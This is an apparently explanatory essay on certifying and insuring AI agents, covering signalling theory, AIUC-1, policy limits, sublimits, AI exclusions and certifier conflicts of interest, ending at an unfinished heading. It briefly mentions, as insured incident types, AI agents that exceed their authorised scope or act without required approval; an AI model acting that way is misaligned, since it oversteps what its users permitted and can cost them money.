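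The table assumes that every vendor takes the test. If Spence's condition partly holds, some unsafe vendors stay away and the certificate becomes more informative. For example, if only a third of the 100 unsafe vendors apply, the stricter test certifies 95 safe vendors and about 10 unsafe ones, which raises the chance that a certified vendor is safe to about 90%. A buyer learns little from a missing certificate while the scheme is new, because most vendors without one have never applied.

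### Why buyers see a pass and not a score

A detailed score would tell a buyer more than a badge does, and one influential theory predicts that sellers will volunteer it. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box of apples who doesn't have to say how many are inside but may not lie about it. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", a buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer should assume the box is empty. Sellers expect this reasoning, so they all reveal the true number.

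A buyer who reasoned like this about AI agents would assume that a vendor advertising thousands of tests but no pass rate got the worst result that still earns the badge. That assumption would often be too harsh. Grossman's argument requires that disclosure costs nothing, that buyers can check it afterwards, and that they know the seller has the information. Vendors may not meet the first condition if they fear that disclosure would help attackers. The argument still gives buyers a sensible reason to ask for the pass rate and to count a refusal against the vendor.

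The certifier may also prefer to reveal little. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) showed that in a class of markets, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above a minimum standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

Celik and Strausz (2026), in *Informative Certification*, explain the logic with an extreme case, a certificate that contains no test results. In a version with invented numbers, the values of AI agents are spread evenly between $0 and $100,000, and each vendor knows the value of its own agent. A certifier charges just under $50,000 and certifies every agent that is not completely worthless. Buyers pay $50,000 for a certified agent, because that is the average value, and nothing for an uncertified one, because they assume it is worthless. Every vendor with a working agent therefore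 has to buy the certificate. The certifier collects almost all the money, and buyers learn almost nothing.

If the certifier published exact scores, it would lose at least half its customers, because a vendor whose agent is worth $20,000 would not pay $50,000 to prove it. *On the (Ir)Relevance of Fee Structures in Certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that this problem comes from the flat fee. If the fee could rise with the grade, the certifier could publish everything and earn just as much. But regulators blamed fees of that sort for inflated credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, since a rater that earns more from good grades has a reason to award them. A flat fee removes that incentive but leads to a vaguer certificate.

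According to Lizzeri, competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. There are several certification schemes for AI agents, but ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certify such different things that they are not close substitutes. AIUC is the only issuer of AIUC-1 certificates, which gives it some of the market power in Lizzeri's model, but it must persuade buyers that its certificate means something before vendors will pay for it.

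Pass/fail labels are common in other markets too. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that such labels are likely to dominate whenever sellers choose which information to provide, even without a monopoly. In their model, a monopoly certifier sets a higher standard but tests fewer products. Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2018), in *Coarse Grades*, note that Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, typically keeps exact results confidential. They also compare two American energy labels. The voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the EnergyGuide label, which is mandatory for large appliances, gives actual energy use.

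Celik and Strausz revise Lizzeri's pessimistic result by separating what sellers already know from what they learn from testing. When a dealer has a used car certified, even the dealer may learn something, such as the exact wear on the tyres. Celik and Strausz prove that a monopoly certifier will get sellers to reveal everything they know, by offering a range of contracts and letting buyers see which one each seller picks. But it will test less than it could, and in some cases not at all. If it offered weak sellers a highly informative test, strong sellers would want that contract too, since they are more likely to do well on the test. The certifier would have to give the strong sellers a discount to keep them on their own contract.

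This finding is worrying for AI because a vendor may not know how its own agent behaves under attack, and testing is the main thing a certifier can add. The reassuring half of the result is also less certain to hold, because it depends on buyers seeing what each vendor chose. AIUC-1 vendors choose which agent to certify, and some controls are optional, but the badge looks the same whatever they chose.

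A certificate can still raise quality when it reveals little. In *Strategic Certification and Provision of Quality*, Albano and Lizzeri (2001) find that a certifier gives sellers more reason to improve their products, though quality stays lower than it would if buyers were fully informed. All these models also assume that the certifier reports honestly, which leaves aside whether it has a reason to be lenient.

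### How a promise to pay can reveal risk

Some qualities are too complicated to describe in advance but easy to recognise when they are missing. Grossman gives the example of a lawyer, who could spend hours explaining past cases or say, "Pay me $1,000 if I lose and $10,000 if I win." A bad lawyer could not afford to make that offer. An AI vendor could similarly promise to compensate customers whenever its agent causes a loss, and the promise would cost an unsafe vendor more than a safe one.

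Grossman argues that a buyer with a complete warranty does not need to know the product's quality, because the warranty makes up for any failure. A buyer should therefore be suspicious of a seller that offers only a partial warranty. This reasoning assumes that customers cannot cause failures, which is doubtful for AI agents that customers configure and connect to their own data.

Insurance differs from a warranty because someone other than the vendor pays. Grossman observes that people can buy theft insurance, but not from the company that sold them the burglar alarm. An insurance policy reflects the alarm's quality only if the insurer knows which alarms are good and charges accordingly, which he thought was rare.

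The insurer's judgement would show in the premium. In the invented example below, one vendor has a 1% chance of a loss during the year and another has a 5% chance, and any loss uses up the whole limit. The fair premium, which covers the expected payments but no expenses or profit, is the chance of a loss multiplied by the limit.

| Chance of a loss | Fair premium, $10 million limit | Fair premium, $1 million limit |
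|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $50,000 |

A customer can't tell which of two vendors is safer just from knowing that each has a $10 million policy. If the customer also knew each premium, they could divide it by the limit to get the insurer's estimate of the risk. Vendors rarely publish these details, as ElevenLabs' announcement showed. The customer would also need the other terms, because a large retention or a broad exclusion lowers the premium without making the agent safer.

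A low limit weakens the signal further by shrinking the difference between the two premiums from $400,000 to $40,000. The effect is clearest for a startup with $1 million in assets and an agent that could cause a $10 million loss. Without insurance, the startup can lose only its $1 million before going bankrupt, so its own expected loss is $10,000 if it is safe and $50,000 if it is unsafe. The $10 million policy removes that loss but costs $100,000 or $500,000, for a net cost of $90,000 if the startup is safe and $450,000 if it is unsafe. If showing the policy to customers brings in an extra $300,000 of profit, only the safe startup will buy it, which satisfies Spence's condition.

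The $1 million policy would not save either startup from bankruptcy after a $10 million loss, so it is useful to them only as a signal. Both will buy it, because it costs only $10,000 or $50,000 and brings $300,000 of extra profit, so being insured does not distinguish them. How much insured status reveals about the safety of real AI companies therefore depends heavily on how low their policy limits are.

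### Who buys insurance, and what they do afterwards

If the insurer did not know each vendor's risk, it would have to charge safe and unsafe vendors the same. With equal numbers of each, the fair premium for $10 million of cover would be $300,000, which is three times what a safe vendor's risk justifies and less than an unsafe vendor's risk justifies. Some safe vendors would go without cover. The remaining customers would be riskier on average, so the insurer would have to raise the premium towards $500,000, which would drive out more safe vendors.

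Adverse selection is the tendency of riskier customers to want insurance more. Akerlof used it to explain why Americans over 65 had difficulty buying medical insurance. As the price rose, the people still willing to pay were increasingly those who expected to be ill. In a market like that, insured status would be a sign of higher risk.

Insurers that cannot observe their customers' risks can learn about them by varying the amount of cover as well as the price. *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1976) studies insurers that offer full cover at a high rate and partial cover at a low rate. High-risk customers choose full cover because they are more likely to need it. Low-risk customers accept partial cover for the lower rate. They would prefer full cover at that rate, but insurers cannot offer it to them without a way to verify that they are low-risk.

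With the earlier figures, the insurer might offer $10 million of cover at 5% of the limit or $1 million at 1%. The unsafe vendor will turn down the cheaper policy if it is afraid enough of having to pay the other $9 million itself. A small policy would then indicate a safer vendor, which is consistent with the point about low limits if the customer also knows the rate. A low limit at a low rate suggests that the vendor is safer, but a vendor with a low limit and an unknown rate might be a safe one that wanted a bargain or a risky one that no insurer would cover for more.

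This kind of sorting also needs customers with enough assets to lose. A thinly funded startup that would go bankrupt after a large loss anyway has little reason to pay for protection against it, so it may pick the small, cheap policy even if its agent is dangerous. Even without this problem, Rothschild and Stiglitz show that the sorting can break down when there are few high-risk customers, because a rival insurer can then profit by offering a single policy that both groups prefer.

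Insurance can also create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a policy memo, suggests that an insured AI company might, for example, run shallower evaluations, test its security against only the obvious attacks, and launch riskier products. It also predicts that companies will shift effort to safeguards that are easy to display but do less to reduce harm. A vendor that was careful when it bought its policy may therefore become less careful while still advertising the same policy.

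The memo describes several standard remedies. A retention makes the vendor pay part of each loss, premiums that rise after a claim make carelessness expensive, and inspections let the insurer check that promised safeguards exist. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, accepts that moral hazard is a danger but argues that insurers can reduce harm when companies already had too little reason to take care. The bankrupt startup, for example, would have left most of a $10 million loss to its victims, so an insurer facing that loss has more reason to demand precautions than the startup had to take them. Trout is a research fellow at AIUC, but did the research before joining and without its funding.

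### When an insurer acts as a certifier

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made the classic case for insurance as a substitute for regulation in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012). As *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance* summarises their argument, favourable insurance terms can work as a private certification of a company's safety practices, but only to the extent that the insurer investigates those practices before setting the terms (underwriting) and checks on them afterwards (monitoring).

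Insured status can reveal something about safety because an insurer loses money when it misjudges a vendor's risk. If it charges a dangerous vendor $100,000 when the fair premium is $500,000, it can expect to lose $400,000 a year. A certifier with no share in the losses would suffer only indirectly, through damage to its reputation. Trout also sees proof of insurance as an efficient way for vendors to signal quality, and attributes the boom in AI insurance startups to distrust between young vendors and corporate customers.

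The condition is hard to meet. The memo warns that insurers in a hurry fall back on rough indicators such as revenue, sector and a basic checklist. They might put two AI developers in the same price band even though only one evaluates its models rigorously. The careful developer then subsidises the careless one, and even a customer who found out the premium would learn little more than the company's size. Trout concedes that insurers who price this way lose a key means of rewarding care, but points out that their premiums still rise with the scale of a company's activity and so discourage reckless expansion. That would benefit society, but it would not help a customer choose between two vendors of the same size.

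CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that insurers mostly cannot meet the condition yet, because they can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether the safeguards customers describe exist. Trout is more hopeful, because an insurer can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails, which was never possible with a nuclear power station. Trout also notes that cyber insurers used to rely on annual questionnaires and now scan their customers' systems continuously. CSIS draws the opposite lesson from cyber insurance, which it says took about 20 years to mature and never developed the verification insurers would have needed to control risk as well as price it.

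Trout is more convincing about what insurers could do, but CSIS better describes what most of them do now. Some insurers are exceptions, though their policies differ in how much they reveal about safety. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. The answers mostly show what a company says it does. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, insures the performance of an AI tool for screening mortgages after evaluating the tool itself. A bank considering that tool knows an outsider has tested it for one narrow job and will lose money if the evaluation was wrong.

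AIUC's quarterly tests could provide similar evidence for agents, but only if the results affect the price or terms of the cover. Even then, part of the premium may cover a risk that careful and careless vendors share. Thousands of companies build agents on the same few models, and, as the memo notes, one faulty update could cause losses for all of them at once.

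## How little can a product be covered for and still be called insured?

A vendor with any policy in force can truthfully call itself insured, however little the policy would pay. HSB, a Munich Re company, sells AI liability cover for small and midsized businesses through other insurers. Those insurers can approve limits of up to $100,000 on their own authority, according to IA Magazine's *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*. AIUC advertises limits of up to $50 million, 500 times as much. The limit is only one of the terms that decide how much of a loss the insurer will pay.

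### What a $5 million policy pays

In a hypothetical case, a fault in a vendor's AI agent costs 40 business customers $400,000 each, or $16 million in all. The vendor's liability policy has an aggregate limit of $5 million, the most the insurer will pay on all claims in the policy period. Defending the claims costs $1 million, which also comes out of the limit. That leaves $4 million for the customers, a quarter of their losses.

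If the insurer settled claims in full as they arrived, the first ten customers would recover everything, instead of all forty recovering 25 cents on the dollar. The other thirty would have to pursue whatever assets the vendor had left.

Other terms can change the result a great deal. The table keeps the same losses and defence costs and ignores the retention.

| Policy terms | Left for customers | Per dollar of loss |
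|---|---|---|
| $5 million aggregate limit, defence costs paid on top | $5 million | 31 cents |
| $5 million aggregate limit, defence costs paid from the limit | $4 million | 25 cents |
| The same, with a $2 million limit per claim and all 40 losses treated as one claim | $1 million | 6 cents |
| $5 million aggregate limit with a $500,000 sublimit for AI, defence costs paid on top | $500,000 | 3 cents |

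Liability policies often treat losses with a common cause as a single claim. This hurts customers when a per-claim limit applies, but it can help them when there is a per-claim retention. With a retention of $500,000 per claim, the insurer would pay nothing on 40 separate claims of $400,000, but if they were combined into one claim, the retention would apply only once.

A sublimit is a lower cap on one kind of loss within a larger policy. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that some insurers now apply sublimits to AI-related losses, and the cyber-risk company Kovrr (2026) reports that some carriers set theirs at close to a tenth of the policy limit. A vendor with such a policy could advertise $5 million of insurance when only $500,000 of it applied to its AI agent's mistakes.

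### Which losses count

A policy pays only for the kinds of loss its wording describes. HSB's AI policy covers claims of bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel and invasion of privacy. The wrong answer that Air Canada's chatbot gave Jake Moffatt caused a purely financial loss, which is the most likely harm from a refund chatbot and is not on HSB's list.

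Under Munich Re's aiSure, on the market since 2018, the insurer and the policyholder agree on a target accuracy or error rate for a particular AI deployment, and the policy pays out if the system does worse, as CSIS explains. If the agreed error rate is 2%, for example, the policy pays out when the rate rises to 5%. It does not pay out when the rate is 1%, even if one of those errors costs a customer $400,000. This suits a bank that screens thousands of mortgages better than a business worried about one disastrous mistake.

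Some policies cover only part of an incident. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 kinds of AI threat. It gives the example of a fake video of an executive that leads an employee to transfer money. A deepfake endorsement (an amendment to a policy) may pay for responding to the incident, but whether the transferred money is covered depends on the wording of a separate crime policy. In 2024 the engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million to this kind of fraud.

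Cowbell, an insurance provider for small and midsized companies, announced a broader policy in November 2026, with cover available from January 1, 2027. The policy is triggered by an "AI Incident". According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), this includes cases where an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without required approval, exposes data or produces inaccurate output. The policy may pay for claims against the business as well as the business's own losses, such as money lost in a payment that nobody approved or usage charges from an agent stuck in a loop.

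Even this description leaves it unclear whether a case like Moffatt's would be covered. The inaccurate answer would be an AI Incident, but the liability claims that Cowbell lists are for discrimination, copyright or trademark infringement, bodily injury and property damage. But *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports an example scenario from Cowbell in which a bookkeeping firm's AI agent files tax returns with outdated rates and clients sue the firm over penalties and interest, which are financial losses like Moffatt's. Cowbell's list is not exhaustive, so only the policy wording can settle the question.

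In the bookkeeping scenario, the clients' lawsuits could also come too late to be covered. A tax authority may not notice a wrong return for a year or more, and a claims-made policy generally covers only claims made during the policy period.

**Conditions and model changes.** Insurers may also make cover depend on what the policyholder told them. According to Ropes & Gray, some now require policyholders to disclose their AI use and governance, so weak governance can affect whether the insurer pays as well as the price of cover. Cowbell assesses how a business monitors its AI tools, what authority they have and what controls apply. If a vendor says that a human approves every refund above $500 and later removes that step, it gives its insurer a reason to dispute a claim.

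A vendor that changes models several times a year could also end up with a policy that describes a product it no longer sells. An insurer might tie cover to a named model, require notice of any major change, or cover whatever model the vendor runs. Cowbell's announcement includes "model drift", where a system performs worse as conditions change, but does not address a deliberate switch to another model.

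Definitions in older policies can also limit what they cover. CSIS cites advice that security chiefs check how their cyber and technology policies define "user". If the word means an employee or contractor, the policy may not cover what an AI agent does on its own.

### Whom the policy pays

A vendor's liability policy pays only what the vendor owes. In *Chatbots Can Go Awry. Is There an Insurance Hedge for That?* (Weldon, 2025), Michael Giuliano of the broker McGill and Partners says that under a typical errors and omissions policy, the customer would have to sue the technology provider to access the coverage.

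Rosanes (2026), in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, notes that a developer may defend itself by arguing that the customer misconfigured the agent or gave it too much access. The insurer will often have the same interest in making that argument, since it owes nothing if the customer was at fault.

The contract can also reduce what the vendor owes. OpenAI's standard business terms cap its total liability to a customer at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that such caps are typical of AI vendors. Suppose each of the 40 customers paid $60,000 a year under a contract with that cap. The vendor would owe them $2.4 million in total, which the $4 million left in the policy would cover. Each customer would receive $60,000, or 15% of its $400,000 loss, even if the vendor had a $50 million policy.

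AIUC's cover is hard to classify because neither Insurance Journal nor Fortune makes clear whether customers have rights of their own under a vendor's policy. Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) describes it as liability cover "for AI vendors and their customers in case an agent fails", and Fortune (2025) also reported that the policies would cover both. CSIS counts ElevenLabs, a vendor, among AIUC's policyholders.

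A performance guarantee gives the customer a more direct claim. Leung and colleagues describe aiSure as backing a vendor's guarantee to its customers, and Armilla sells a similar warranty. Giuliano says the warranty pays if a chatbot operates outside its agreed parameters and causes a financial loss. The customer has to prove that the system missed its target, which is usually easier than proving negligence.

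### What AI policies offer

The table compares seven kinds of AI cover. Besides the sources above, it uses Armilla's account of its $25 million policy and, for the losses AIUC covers, Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends startups to join. The details of Testudo, a startup backed by Lloyd's insurers, come from *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by Big I, an association of insurance agents. "Not stated" means these public descriptions omit the term, though the policy itself must state it.

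| Cover | What it covers | Known gaps | Most it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC | False statements, data leaks, intellectual property claims, errors in using tools | Not stated | Up to $50 million |
| Armilla | Financial loss from inaccurate output or poor performance, agent failures, privacy claims, property damage, some regulatory costs | Not stated | Up to $25 million |
| Munich Re aiSure | Performance below an agreed target | Errors within the target | Not stated |
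| HSB | Bodily injury, property damage, personal and advertising injury | Purely financial loss not listed | Partner insurers can approve up to $100,000; maximum not stated |
| Testudo | Financial loss from errors, intellectual property, defamation, injury, damage, data disclosure | AI developers and vendors cannot buy it | Not stated |
| CFC | AI wording within technology, professional, cyber and other policies | Not stated | Not stated |
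| Cowbell | The business's own losses and claims from an "AI Incident" | Not stated; starts in January 2027 | Not stated |

The table omits retentions because none of these descriptions gives one. Insurers have an ordinary reason to leave them out, since they set many terms customer by customer. But they can publish a maximum limit, as Cowbell (2026) did when it advertised up to $10 million for Prime One, a separate cyber policy for larger companies that also covers AI incidents.

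Two of the products cover opposite kinds of customers. Testudo covers companies that use other firms' generative AI, and at launch it would not insure companies that sell or modify AI systems. AXA XL's generative AI endorsement covers companies that develop or deploy their own models, but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT. An airline that uses a supplier's chatbot might be able to buy from Testudo, but the supplier could not.

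In June 2026, CFC instead added AI wording to ordinary policies across seven product lines. Recamara (2026), in *CFC adds affirmative AI cover to its IP policy*, reported an addition for intellectual property in September. This may be more useful to a customer than a separate policy because two insurers have less room to argue that the other should pay.

Leung and colleagues found that AIUC advertises cover for 44 of the 55 threats, compared with 30 for Armilla's liability policy and 12 for aiSure. They counted a threat as covered if a product page named it or described the cover broadly enough to include it, and they warn that actual policy wordings would give lower figures. The count therefore measures the breadth of cover each product advertises. aiSure has the lowest count but one of the most precise triggers, and a buyer may be better off with a narrow promise that is easy to enforce.

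### Why exclusions help sell AI policies

The Insurance Services Office, a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording for American insurers and is the most important source of the AI exclusions that push businesses towards specialist policies. Despite the shared initials, it has no connection with the standards body behind ISO/IEC 42001.

Three Verisk forms for general liability policies took effect in January 2026, and insurers can choose whether to use them. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for three kinds of harm when they are "arising out of" generative AI: injuries to people, damage to property, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 excludes coverage for injury and damage under a separate policy for products and completed work. The definition of generative AI in Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion*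 (2025) includes any machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", so it would apply to practically every AI agent.

The exclusion's words "arising out of" require a connection with AI, but AI need not have done most of the work. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes describes a contractor that uses AI for one estimate on an otherwise conventional job. If someone later makes a claim over that project, the exclusion could apply.

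For a refund chatbot, the Verisk forms matter less than they seem to, because general liability policies do not usually cover purely financial losses anyway. An exclusion by the insurer W. R. Berkley matters more because it is written for errors and omissions policies, among others. It removes cover for "any actual or alleged use" of AI "by any person or entity", so an airline with that exclusion could lose its cover because its supplier used AI, or merely because a passenger alleged that somebody did. The law firm Haynes Boone found a clause in an actual policy that is narrower in one respect, as it applies only to AI use by the policyholder. The firm advises that such clauses are negotiable.

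Rosanes cites figures from Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, showing 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there were none. Because the records are counted by state, one insurer's form could appear dozens of times.

Regulators have rarely objected. CSIS cites a report that they approved more than 80% of the requests from large insurers. Big I's *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports a lower approval rate, just over 41%, but also that fewer than 1% were refused outright, so much of the difference may be filings still awaiting a decision.

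Insurers with permission to use an AI exclusion may not be using it. AIG has said it has no current plans to implement the one it filed. In Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026), Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard forms, did not know how many insurers had adopted them. Alana McMullin, a lawyer quoted in the same article, expects rapid adoption but points out that a policy with a broad AI exclusion is harder to sell when every business uses AI. Verisk confirmed in July that it was drafting another exclusion for AI agents.

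Sellers of AI policies use these exclusions in their marketing. Armilla announced its $25 million limit "as Traditional Insurers Retreat from AI Risk", and a co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95% of carriers would immediately use the Verisk forms. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported in its headline that Harbor had raised $10 million "to insure the gap". A business with the CG 40 47 exclusion does have a gap, and HSB's policy fits it closely because it covers the same three kinds of harm that the exclusion removes.

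A business whose existing policy doesn't exclude AI has more reason to be sceptical of a new AI policy. AIUC's report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that insurers' exposure to AI agents is largely unpriced in existing policies, and Rosanes puts the share at more than 90%. That is alarming for insurers, but it means a customer's old policy may pay for an AI loss. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* notes that some in the industry consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. An old errors and omissions policy with a $10 million limit and no mention of AI could be worth more than a new AI policy with a $100,000 limit, although the policyholder might have to argue for the money.

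### The case for modest limits

Low limits are normal in a new line of insurance. The first cyber policies, in the late 1990s, had narrow terms and what the Geneva Association, an insurance think tank, later called "very low coverage limits". Insurers had no record of past losses to price from, so promising more would have been reckless. By the late 2010s American businesses were paying several billion dollars a year for cyber insurance. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that coverage limits for AI could reach the billions by 2030, but only if the industry cooperates on matters such as incident data and standards.

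A modest policy is also much better than none. If the vendor in the example had no insurance and only $500,000 in assets, its 40 customers would recover at most 3 cents on the dollar, and probably less after legal costs. With the policy, they could recover 25 cents. A $25 million policy without unusual exclusions would easily have covered Moffatt's C$812 and roughly matched Arup's loss. A catastrophic loss could exceed it, but few customers of a refund chatbot are worried about that.

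This is a good defence of insurers that offer low limits, but a weaker defence of vendors that advertise insurance without stating the limit, because their customers cannot tell a small policy from a large one.

Evidence of actual payments would help show how much these policies are worth, but little of it is public. Rosanes cites a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients had already had AI-related losses. The figure does not show which policies paid, or whether they paid in full. Cowbell's scenarios describe hypothetical claims under a policy that had not yet gone on sale. According to McMullin, there was no leading court case on how to interpret the new exclusions as of July 2026. Insurers seldom publish individual claims, so vendors and their brokers are the best people to ask.

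### What to ask an insured vendor

A buyer can start by asking for the policy's declarations page, which gives the main terms, and all the endorsements. A certificate of insurance, the short summary that brokers issue, usually shows the limits but not the exclusions. These questions cover the terms most likely to matter:

- Who is the policyholder, which carrier would pay, and does the policy give us any rights of our own?
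- What are the limits per claim and in aggregate, and how much of this year's aggregate have other claims already used?
- Is there a lower limit for AI, and do legal costs come out of it?
- How large is the retention, and could you afford to pay it if many customers claimed at once?
- If one fault harmed all your customers, would the insurer treat that as one claim or many?
- Would the policy cover a purely financial loss from a wrong answer, with no data breach, injury or damage?
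- Which exclusions mention AI, contracts or intellectual property?
- Does the policy cover the model and tools we will be using, and what happens to the cover when you change them?
- If we discover a mistake two years from now, which policy will respond?
- Does our contract limit what you owe us to less than the insurance would pay?
- Has this insurer paid or refused any claim under the same wording?

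## Do certifiers and insurers have reasons to be lenient?

A certifier may lose a customer by failing a vendor, and it may never learn that a vendor it passed was bad. An insurer, by contrast, can expect to pay claims if it accepts a bad vendor. AIUC both certifies AI agents and insures them. Its critics think this combination makes its certificates less trustworthy, while its founders think it makes them more trustworthy.

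### The objection to AIUC

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Lenny Zeltser points out that AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. It also accredits the auditors. AIUC is open about this and lists "certification, auditing, and insurance for AI agents" in its description of itself in an announcement by the accounting firm KPMG. Zeltser reports that security researcher Zack Korman sees conflicts of interest at every step. According to Mindgard, Korman's argument holds regardless of how AIUC has arranged its insurance business.

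Suppose a refund agent gives a wrong answer in 2% of its tests. AIUC designed the tests, decides whether 2% is good enough, and can sell the vendor a policy if it is. Each new certificate makes the standard better known, which helps AIUC attract more vendors. These incentives don't show that AIUC has ever passed an agent it should have failed, and neither Zeltser nor Mindgard gives an example.

The vendor also has some control, because it chooses the certificate's scope and the auditor. Audit firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser writes that promises of "fast and easy" work have threatened the credibility of SOC reports, the older attestations about a software vendor's controls. An AIUC-1 auditor might likewise go easy on a vendor's documents to keep its business, but not on the attack tests, because AIUC runs those. Vendors therefore can't choose a more lenient tester within the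 scheme, but buyers depend heavily on AIUC to test strictly.

Keeping certification and insurance in one company also has an advantage, because a company that sees both test results and insurance claims can learn which tests predict losses and revise its standard accordingly. Kvist told Goldman that AIUC would track where agents go wrong. Separate firms might never share that information with each other.

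The closest precedent Zeltser gives is credit rating, in which companies pay the agencies that rate them. AIUC's founders answer that AIUC has a reason to be strict because it would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. In Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, they trace the idea to the fire insurer Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Kvist also compares certification to airbags, because a car with airbags is cheaper to insure and an agent that passes the audit could be too.

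The Transformer article adds that insurers have a financial reason to help people adopt AI, since adoption opens a new market for them. This also gives them a reason to be lenient, because a new insurance business that turns away every AI agent it has doubts about will have few customers.

The founders' answer also applies only to agents that AIUC insures. UiPath and Intercom announced their certificates without mentioning insurance. If a certified vendor has no policy from AIUC, a failure by its agent may damage AIUC's reputation but will not lead to a claim. The same is true of any harm that a policy excludes.

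### Who pays when a certified agent fails?

The "underwriting" in AIUC's full name means deciding which risks to accept and at what price, which a company can do with somebody else's money. Mindgard writes that AIUC is not a licensed carrier and works for commission as a managing general agent (MGA). A licensed partner would therefore owe the claims, and Mindgard names Beazley as one such partner.

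Mindgard sells AI security testing and attributes this account to media reports it does not identify, so the evidence is thin. But AIUC's own statements are consistent with it. Coverager quoted AIUC as saying at launch that "the world's most trusted insurers" backed its policies, which would be an odd thing to say if AIUC paid claims itself. AIUC told Goldman at the time that it could not yet name its insurance partners. Beazley does business at Lloyd's of London, so the account also fits the report that Lloyd's insurance backs Lovable's certificate.

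*Investigating an insurance for AI startup*, written by people who had planned to found an MGA, explains that an MGA finds a reinsurer to pay claims instead of using its own money. If AIUC works this way, a loss on a certified agent falls directly on the carrier and only indirectly on AIUC.

An MGA can make money on a policy that the carrier expects to lose money on. In a hypothetical case, a vendor with a risky AI agent pays a premium of $100,000 and has expected losses of $150,000 for the year. The MGA earns a 20% commission, or $20,000 before its own expenses. The carrier receives the remaining $80,000 and expects to pay $150,000 in claims, so it expects to lose $70,000. The MGA would earn the same commission on the same premium if the vendor had no expected losses.

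Many carriers deal with this problem by giving the MGA a share of their profit, often called a contingent or profit commission. Mindgard says that AIUC's arrangement "may" include one. Suppose the carrier makes a comfortable profit on the MGA's other policies and pays the MGA a share *s* of the total. Adding the risky vendor lowers that profit by $70,000, so the MGA's income changes by:

*$20,000 − s × $70,000*

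| MGA's share of the carrier's profit | Effect of the risky policy on the MGA's income |
|---|---|
| None | $20,000 gain |
| 20% | $6,000 gain |
| About 29% | No change |
| 40% | $8,000 loss |

If the MGA's share of the profit is above 29%, it does better by refusing the vendor. A smaller share reduces the temptation to accept but doesn't remove it. Profit-sharing also stops working in a year when the carrier is already losing money on the MGA's policies, because there is no profit to share and one more bad policy still brings the MGA its full $20,000.

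Certification income makes the conflict worse. If the MGA also made $50,000 on certifying the vendor, it would gain $70,000 in all, and refusing the vendor would leave it worse off unless it received the carrier's entire profit. AIUC has no list price for certification, according to Mindgard, so outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures.

The MGA also risks its future income, because a carrier that keeps losing money will cut the commission or end the contract. Suppose the contract is worth $5 million to the MGA in future income, and each bad policy raises the chance of losing it by one percentage point. Accepting the risky vendor then costs the MGA $50,000 on average, which is more than the commission. AIUC probably has a lot of future income to protect. Kvist predicted a $500 billion market for AI agent insurance by 2030, and a run of claims on certified agents could shut AIUC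 out of it.

How well this works depends on how soon the carrier notices. Liability claims can arrive long after the MGA has collected its commission, and a fast-growing business has more new policies than old ones, so its early results can look better than they are. Carriers therefore also oversee the MGA before claims arrive. AgentInsured's *Lloyd’s London market AI insurance capacity 2026*, from a commercial site on AI insurance, describes the usual contract, called a binding authority. It lists the types of risk the MGA may accept, caps coverage per policy and in total, and specifies the documents the MGA must collect. The carrier can audit the MGA's decisions against these rules.

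The site's example is Armilla, which tests AI systems and also issues policies on behalf of the insurer Chaucer. Lloyd's lists Armilla as both an MGA and a coverholder, its term for a firm that Lloyd's insurers authorise to issue policies for them. Like AIUC, Armilla therefore both judges AI systems and earns commission on insuring them. However, Armilla does not own a widely advertised certification standard, so a lenient judgement would mislead Chaucer more than the public.

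AIUC's reply to its critics is weaker than it sounds, because its financial stake seems to be indirect. It still has more to lose than a rating agency, which gets no share of the profit on a sound bond. The carrier has the best reason to demand strict tests, so buyers who want to rely on the insurance argument need to know which carrier it is and whether it checks AIUC's work. Even a careful carrier may insure a dangerous agent on harsher terms, which the vendor's badge would not show.

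### What happened when clients paid for the verdict

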